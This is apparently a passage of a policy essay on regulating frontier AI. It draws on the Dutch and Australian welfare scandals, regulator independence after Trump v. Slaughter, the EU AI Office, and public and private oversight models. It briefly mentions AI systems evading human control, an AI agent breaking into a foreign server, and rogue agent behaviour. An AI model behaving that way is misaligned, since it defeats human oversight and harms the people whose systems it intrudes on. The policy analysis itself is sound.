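The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it demanded back a whole year's allowance over small errors, such as a missing signature, and treated many parents as fraudsters. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. One of the administration's risk-scoring models used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor.

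In 2014 the administration stopped the allowances of several hundred families who used one childminding agency. The National Ombudsman investigated and reported in August 2017 that the administration had treated them unfairly. But an ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the country's highest administrative court went on upholding full repayment until October 2019. Two journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents kept pursuing the case. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The state offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, and has since recognised about 40,000 parents as wronged.

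Of these bodies, only the data protection authority could impose a fine. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality. In April 2022 it added €3.7 million for a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The fines came more than four years after the ombudsman's report, and none of the money went to the parents.

Another Dutch case, over a system called SyRI, ended sooner. SyRI combined data from many public agencies to pick out people to investigate for fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The authorities did not tell the people it selected. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers challenged the law behind it in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law violated the right to private life. The state had refused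 to disclose how the system calculated risk, so neither the court nor anyone affected could check it for discrimination. The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. Nobody received compensation, but the claimants won without first having to prove that the system had ruined someone.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared people's welfare claims with their tax records. The tax records showed income for a whole year, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the yearly figure by 26. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits for the other half, when she had no income. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and calculate that she owed money. People then had to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

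Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that this method was legal. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people could not rely on his ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether it was lawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

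Robodebt ended after a legal aid service took one woman's case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

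In both countries, somebody in authority had identified the problem by 2017, but the practice continued for more than two further years, so better detection alone would have achieved little. The ombudsmen lacked the power to suspend a scheme while a court decided whether it was legal, and the Australian ombudsman also needed a way to get the government's legal advice. An AI regulator might not have had jurisdiction over Robodebt, because the scheme divided one number by another according to a rule that officials had written, and the EU's AI Act does not generally treat such software as AI.

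### The Joint Committee's proposal

In September 2026, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a plan that would cover both companies and the state. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, is separate from the Commons committee that proposed a regulator in November. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes prisons profiling inmates in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and cameras recognising people in public without their consent. At least 13 British regulators deal with some aspect of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none has AI as its main task.

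The committee wants an AI Bill that bans some uses and requires prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, with one independent body to enforce the law. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says this body could order a system's withdrawal and grant remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the person affected. A Dutch parent with access to such a body would not have needed to wait for a parliamentary inquiry. The committee also rightly said that the "mere presence" of a human in an automated decision is not meaningful human involvement, since an official who approves every recommendation does not protect the people affected.

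Not everyone agrees that Britain needs a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out that an Act would take time and that a single body might not know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

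A regulator's budget may matter as much as its legal powers. Computer Weekly reports that the budget of Britain's equality regulator has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which is a large cut after inflation. A government that dislikes being supervised can weaken a regulator this way without amending its statute.

The government had two months to answer. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

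### Are rights too vague for engineers and too slow for catastrophes?

Testing whether a model respects equality is harder than testing whether it answers a question about nerve gas, partly for a mathematical reason. A fraud model might check two groups of 1,000 people, where 200 people in group A and 100 in group B have made false claims. Suppose it catches 80% of the false claims in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are innocent. The model is equal on those two measures, but it flags 160 of the 800 innocent people in group A (20%) and only 80 of the 900 in group B (9%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when the rate of false claims differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on all three measures at once. The right to equal treatment doesn't specify which measure the engineer should choose.

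Risk scores don't remove that choice either. Somebody has to decide how bad it is to accuse an innocent person, and a rights-based law at least makes the decision-maker defend the answer to the people it affects. Technical standards can settle some of the detail. The EU recognised its first standard under the AI Act in October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard explains how providers of high-risk systems should manage quality, and providers that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management. A court can't use it to decide whether a particular difference between groups is discrimination. But the worst failures in the Dutch and Australian cases were obvious, such as treating an average income as a record of actual pay.

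The objection about speed is more serious, since courts mostly act after the harm is done. But human rights law does require states to prevent some harms in advance. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the state had violated the right to life by failing to take the necessary precautions. By the same reasoning, a government that knows of a specific danger from an AI system may have a duty to regulate it before anyone dies.

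*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee would go further and prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade effective human control. This answers the complaint that rights deal only with small, individual harms. But the right to life doesn't set a threshold for how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous, or for which test results should lead to a ban. The expert warning in Istanbul concerned a known gas at a known site, whereas specialists disagree about whether a given model could escape control. Engineers and risk analysts will have to set that threshold, and courts can then check whether the regulator had evidence for it and applied it equally to every developer.

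## How can a regulator be independent of government and industry?

A regulator is unlikely to treat every developer equally if a president can dismiss its head over an unwelcome decision, or if a developer can threaten its funding. Legislators have to do more than declare the regulator independent. They have to write several protections into its statute, each against a different kind of pressure.

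### The parts of independence

Appointment rules make it harder for a government to fill a regulator with loyalists, or for an industry to fill it with its own people. A law can require that the legislature approve appointees, that they have relevant expertise, and that they hold no shares in AI companies. It can also limit how many members belong to one party. At the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), no more than three of the five commissioners can be from the same party.

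Fixed terms that end in different years prevent one government from replacing everybody at once. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The Federal Reserve has seven governors, so one term ends every two years and a president can normally expect to fill two seats in four years, though early resignations often give presidents more.

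Removal protection stops a government from dismissing officials as punishment for their decisions. Without it, a president could dismiss an official with a 14-year term at any time.

A protected budget prevents a government from weakening the regulator by cutting its funding. The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from government securities it owns, as Caputo notes, so it doesn't need yearly funding from Congress. A levy on AI companies could serve the same purpose if the law fixes the amount and the companies can't bargain over it.

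If a regulator controls its own staffing, ministers can't empty it through hiring freezes and transfers. Cooling-off rules, which make departing staff wait before working for companies they regulated, address pressure from industry.

The last protection is freedom from instruction, meaning that ministers may not tell the regulator how to decide a case. By contrast, in February 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC and similar agencies to submit important draft rules to the White House and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law.

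A regulator's protected budget and its head's protection from dismissal depend on each other. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's income so that hostile legislators couldn't cut off its money. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the president's power to dismiss the bureau's head. Trump dismissed the head in February 2025, and within days the acting replacement, Russell Vought, requested no money for the next quarter, so the protected budget was of no use.

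### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The US Supreme Court has now ruled out protecting most American regulators from dismissal without cause. The FTC's founding law gives its commissioners seven-year terms and lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, he alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

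Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same clause. The Supreme Court had upheld the protection in that case because it regarded the FTC's work as mainly judicial and legislative. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts based the U.S. Supreme Court's decision on the Constitution's grant of executive power to one president. He reasoned that the president needs officers to help carry out the laws, and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the first Congress, which accepted the president's power to dismiss officers when it created the first government departments in 1789. The majority held that the FTC does executive work when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies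 and sues them in court.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the historical record is too unsettled to show that the Constitution forbids independent agencies. She pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, the convention that drafted it didn't debate the subject, and early American writers disagreed about it. Congress had also been creating independent agencies since 1887. Her list of agencies whose removal protections are now in doubt includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

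### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court let her stay in office while she fights the dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. A government could use an accusation to get round a rule that allows dismissal only for cause, so a statute should also say who judges the accusation and guarantee a hearing before any dismissal.

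The *Cook* majority upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection because of the country's long tradition of independent monetary policy. Justices on both sides of *Slaughter* found this hard to reconcile with that ruling. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas, who thinks no agency should, called the *Cook* majority "incorrect" for protecting some officials and not others, according to Democracy Docket's *Sotomayor*.

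Congress can't avoid *Slaughter* by making the Federal Reserve responsible for regulating AI. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the Court said that Congress may not give the Fed "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy". Supervising AI developers would surely be such a power.

### What Congress could still create

The three bills before Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can already dismiss, so *Slaughter* makes little difference to them. It matters more to the plan in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He proposes a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against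 imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it.

Sunstein would prefer this commission to be independent, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the authority to make it so. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

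A public commitment of this kind mattered during Watergate. In 1973 the incoming attorney general, Elliot Richardson, promised the Senate that the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon would be independent. When Nixon ordered him to dismiss the prosecutor that October, Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but a strong public reaction soon forced the government to appoint another prosecutor. The promise didn't save the first prosecutor's job, but it made his dismissal very damaging to Nixon. It worked because many people were watching, but few would notice if a president replaced an AI commissioner after a dispute about test results. The Senate could strengthen such a promise by refusing to confirm any commissioners until the president had given it in writing.

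Congress can also use voting rules to protect a regulator's independence, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Suppose that three of five AI commissioners belong to the president's party and that a penalty needs four votes. The commission could not punish a company for criticising the president unless a member of the other party agreed. But Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The remaining three could not impose penalties, so a president who wanted no regulation could stop enforcement this way. Similarly, the National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and it had too few for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. Congress could limit the damage by letting inspections and incident reporting continue when seats are empty.

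A body that only tests models might still qualify for removal protection, because the Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power. But the power to make a company hand over a model would probably count as executive, so a protected testing body might depend on voluntary access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have created some agencies if it had known that presidents could dismiss their leaders, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Legislators who design an AI regulator will know this, so they should give it only the powers they would accept under the control of a president they distrust. Any of its commissioners may one day have to do what that president wants or lose their job.

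### The FTC's inquiry and the Super Intelligence Force

The FTC, the agency at the centre of *Slaughter*, is now investigating AI companies. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency confirmed its inquiry on 30 September and has not said whether it has found any violations. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The FTC is also expected to examine METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models.

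The FTC has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It is relying on its authority over unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers. That authority should work well against a company that misled its customers about its safeguards, but less well against one whose safeguards failed even though it had described them honestly.

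When the Court ruled in June, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, whom the president could now dismiss at will. Ferguson also led the FTC when a judge blocked its demand to Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation. This doesn't show that the White House is directing the AI inquiry, and the summer's incidents would give any consumer agency reason to ask questions. But the FTC's structure gives a company little assurance that its politics won't influence the outcome.

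Ferguson is also a leader of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force's job is to coordinate the federal response to AI, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days to write a report, which should be ready in February 2027. Under its charter, the force is to review how companies report breaches to the government and recommend better responses under existing authorities (Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). Wiles can extend the force's term or move its functions to another agency (N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*).

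Published accounts of the charter mention no power to subpoena, fine or halt anyone. The force's head, Jay Clayton, wouldn't get such powers from his main job as director of national intelligence either. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would state explicitly that the director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers.

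Other members do have power through their main jobs. Ferguson can send subpoenas, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, negotiated for it in the dispute with Anthropic. When the force told AI laboratories to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reports. Laboratories have no legal duty to obey the force, but they would be unwise to ignore a request from a group that includes those two men.

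The Super Intelligence Force is also linked to prosecutors through a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, that serves as the department's main contact with the force. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Notification helps prevent two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same company. It could also give the White House early warning of a case against a company it favours or dislikes, unless the department keeps the information to itself.

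### Europe's standard and the AI Office

EU data protection law requires a kind of independence that *Slaughter* forbids. National data protection authorities must act with "complete independence", and the Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in *Commission v Germany* (case C-518/07) in March 2010. The German states had put the authorities that supervised private companies under government oversight. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that the oversight merely ensured that they obeyed the law.

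The Court disagreed. It said that a state government may be a business partner of the company under supervision, or may want the company's data for tax or police work, or may want to protect an important local employer. It held that the mere risk of political influence broke the rule, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please the government. These reasons also apply to AI developers, which sell to governments, hold data that police want and are central to national industrial plans.

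In 2014 the Court also ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early by abolishing his office and creating a new authority. So, at least in data protection, a government can't get around a regulator's protection from early removal by reorganising the office.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, but this requirement does not apply to the AI Office, which is a department of the European Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from governments, but they don't protect the Office from the commissioners themselves, who also negotiate trade agreements and promote the European AI industry.

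| | EU data protection authority | AI Office | US FTC after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, through a transparent procedure | By the Commission | By the president, with the Senate's consent |
| Term | At least four years | None set in the AI Act | Seven years |
| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or loss of qualification | The Commission can reassign the head | At the president's will |
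| Budget | Its own public budget | Part of the Commission's | Set by Congress |
| Staff | Chooses its own | Commission staff | Hires its own, under federal rules |
| Instructions | May not take any | Takes them from the Commission | Must follow the president's legal interpretations |

### American pressure on Brussels

The Commission's several roles make it easier for a foreign government to pressure it over enforcement. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who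 had helped create that law.

The clearest sign of an effect comes from a competition case. At the start of September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business. According to press reports at the time, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced a fine of €2.95 billion on 5 September, a few days late. Nobody outside the Commission can say whether the fine would have been higher without the pressure. But a trade commissioner could not have delayed an independent competition authority's decision in this way.

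It is harder to show that American pressure has affected the EU's AI rules. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as Washington wanted, but dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a delay and the technical standards were late, so it might have postponed them anyway. The Commission's enforcement powers over frontier models started on time in August 2026, and it used them within weeks to question American companies.

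A more independent AI Office could stop trade negotiators from using a pending fine as a bargaining chip. It could do less about visa bans, which target individual officials and cannot be prevented by any EU statute.

### Does legal independence change decisions?

In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied telephone regulation in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. New telephone companies had to pay the old national company a fee to connect calls to its customers, and the regulator controlled the fee. Edwards and Waverman found that fees were higher where the government owned much of the old company, and so gained from high fees, but that this effect was weaker where the regulator had more legal protection from the government.

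The study is useful because it measures decisions and identifies the government's motive. However, countries that protected their regulators may also have been keener on competition, which would have lowered fees anyway. Few governments own large stakes in frontier AI developers, but a government whose army depends on one has a similar reason to regulate it leniently.

A body that is independent in law may not be independent in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). More legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where the rate at which governors left office was a better predictor of inflation. Argentina's governors, for example, had a legal term of four years but lasted about one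 year on average.

Studies differ on whether legal independence makes regulators more independent in practice. Martino Maggetti examined 16 Western European agencies in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop judged practical independence largely by how often agency heads left early, and found that legal protection did help. Both findings can be true, because legal protection can help on average without being necessary or sufficient in every case.

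Governments may also respond to an agency's legal independence by appointing political allies to run it. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik analysed about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016). People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency had more legal independence. Ministers who can't give an agency orders have more reason to choose an ally to lead it, so strong protection against removal needs equally strong appointment rules.

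### The democratic objection

Some people think independence is wrong even if it works. The majority in *Slaughter* cited Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single president leaves no doubt about whom to blame. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, a post for a legal group that opposes independent agencies, Caruso (2026) complains that FTC officials could make policy and punish people "with no meaningful check on their power". That is an exaggeration, because courts could overturn their decisions and Congress could cut their budget or change their law.

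Sotomayor replied that the Court was discarding a democratic system, since elected legislators had written these protections. Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs" (FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*). Elections are also a crude way to control a regulator, because a voter who likes a president's tax policy but dislikes his treatment of one AI company has only one vote to express both opinions. The Court of Justice answered Germany's version of the objection by noting that a parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports from it.

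The objection is stronger for an AI regulator than for a central bank. Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with the monthly figures, and most people agree that high inflation is bad. There is no comparable figure for how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept in exchange for better medicines or a stronger army. Unelected experts have no special claim to answer that question, which is a good reason to leave it to elected politicians, as the Commons committee proposes for Britain. The experts would then apply the answer to particular models. European legislators could still write that division into law. In the United States, a president who can dismiss the experts can pressure them in any individual case.

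## Should one agency, several agencies or private bodies do the work?

Regulating a frontier AI company means setting rules, checking whether the company follows them, punishing it if it doesn't, and funding this work. A legislature can give these tasks to one public agency, spread them across several, or leave some to private bodies. If several bodies share the work, a president who can pressure one regulator has less power over the company.

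### One public agency

Australia's November 2026 proposal is the simplest. Parliament would write mandatory "AI Standards" into law, and a single regulator would enforce them. iTnews reports that developers would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models, and quickly disclose rogue behaviour by agents. The AI Safety Institute would stay separate and provide technical expertise.

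Because of this separation, a developer's engineers may speak more openly to testers, who can't fine their employer. But they will stop if they learn that the testers pass everything on to the regulator, so Australian legislators will have to decide which of the institute's findings the regulator may use.

With one agency, companies know where to report and voters know whom to blame. But lobbyists and ministers then have only one body to pressure, and no other body can step in if it fails. Under Australia's version, the standards would apply to companies that wish to operate in the country, so they might not cover a foreign developer with no Australian business whose AI agent breaks into an Australian server.

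The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also give one official the main role. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. But the Under Secretary could not impose fines. The U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general would have to ask a court for them, up to $1 million a day for each violation.

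A developer's duties would grow with its size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a public safety plan and a yearly outside audit of whether it followed the plan. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the state, to judge whether the plan was good enough. This last duty is important because the yearly audit would not detect a bad plan that the developer followed.

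Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if more efficient training produced dangerous models below the threshold. The bill also defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would therefore be the first to judge which risks society should accept. In Britain, the Commons committee would leave that question to ministers. The Under Secretary would have some control, because a verifier must get its methods approved before it receives a licence.

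The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless it passes by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Several authorities

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

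The main benefit of several authorities is that they are hard to control all at once. Since *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss almost any federal regulator, but not California's attorney general, whom voters elect. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) made this argument for an earlier draft of the federal bill, which let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

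The FRONTIER Act weakens this protection. Once the US Attorney General sued a developer, states could not start their own cases over the same violations, and a court would have to suspend any state case already under way. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle for a small penalty. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

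The best evidence on overlapping supervisors comes from American banking. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied state-chartered banks, which federal and state supervisors take turns examining. The turns largely follow a timetable fixed in advance, so a bank can't pick the gentler examiner, and the researchers could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly offset the downgrades by upgrading more often.

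In states where the gap in leniency between the supervisors was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received during the financial crisis. The researchers attributed the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no evidence that it came from supervisors hoping for jobs at the banks.

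Outsiders could see the state bank supervisors' leniency only because two supervisors examined the same banks, so a second examiner can make capture easier to prove. The study doesn't show that federal officials are always stricter. In AI, the states have passed binding laws while the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. But California collects a great deal of tax from AI companies and their employees, which could one day make its officials as protective of those companies as the state supervisors were of banks.

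Duplication also has drawbacks. A developer that loses control of a model may have to report within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, to different offices that use different definitions. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford the paperwork. The greater risk is that engineers have to write several reports while still trying to contain the model. A shared form and a single reporting portal would remove most of this burden and keep all the enforcers in place.

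Britain has instead tried having existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the government acknowledged in its 2021 strategy that this could produce contradictory rules and overlapping mandates. Four regulators had already set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work. But coordination can't cover an area outside all of their remits, and Ritchie and colleagues propose a new regulator for the development of the most advanced AI.

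### The dispute over pre-emption

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

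States are less exposed to presidential pressure than a federal agency is, and an executive order can't repeal a state's law, but political pressure can still stop a bill. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

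Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws in June. The proposal drew objections from 203 state legislators. The July version covered only transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, but it had no end date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

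The timing in the July bill is a serious flaw. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support the complaint, since developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans, and the largest would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce the duties in their current laws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

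On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a version that would make the federal law a minimum standard. It would override weaker state rules, but states could keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that differing definitions and duties are especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is weak evidence. Schruers's point about small businesses also applies less to frontier laws, which cover few companies, than to state AI laws in general. At a debate with Schruers in December, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime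 in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A federal floor, which states can exceed, seems better than a ceiling. Rules would be less uniform, and courts would have to decide which state laws are stricter. But a president can dismiss the federal regulator, and state laws are among the few protections he can't remove by himself.

### Private bodies

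Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

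Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes voluntary oversight by private bodies. A developer that met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audit could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A government commission would license the private bodies and could revoke a licence if, for example, a body ignored violations.

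California's SB 813 proposed a similar plan, which would have had the state's attorney general accredit the private bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that the bill failed in the 2026 session but that similar proposals are likely to return. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it.

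Private verifiers can pay staff more than governments do and can change their methods without waiting for new rules. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers rather than write one testing method into law. Competition could make verifiers more accurate, but it could also make them more lenient, because the developers they assess are the ones who hire them.

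Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, modelled on FINRA, would avoid that kind of competition. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA and can't take their fees to a rival. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body like this would not risk losing a customer over one harsh report. The industry could still influence it through its board and overall budget, and there would be no competitor to expose its failures. Participation would also be voluntary at first, and the body would be weakest during that period.

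The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is weaker still. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies hire the auditors, and no statute sets a standard for the audits or a penalty for failing one.

| Form | Who sets the rules? | Who checks? | Who punishes? | Who pays for the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
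| Australia's proposal | Parliament | The regulator and independent evaluators | The regulator | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Under Secretary | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Courts, at the request of federal or state attorneys general | Developers |
| State laws | State legislatures | State offices; outside auditors in Illinois | Mainly courts, at the request of state attorneys general | States; developers for audits in Illinois |
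| Ball's proposal | Licensed private bodies | The same private bodies | The private bodies, by withdrawing legal protection | Developers |
| Hassabis's body | The body, under federal supervision | The body | At first nobody; later, no US release without its review | The industry |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House | Auditors hired by the companies | Nobody under the accord | The companies |

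### What happens when companies choose and pay their checkers

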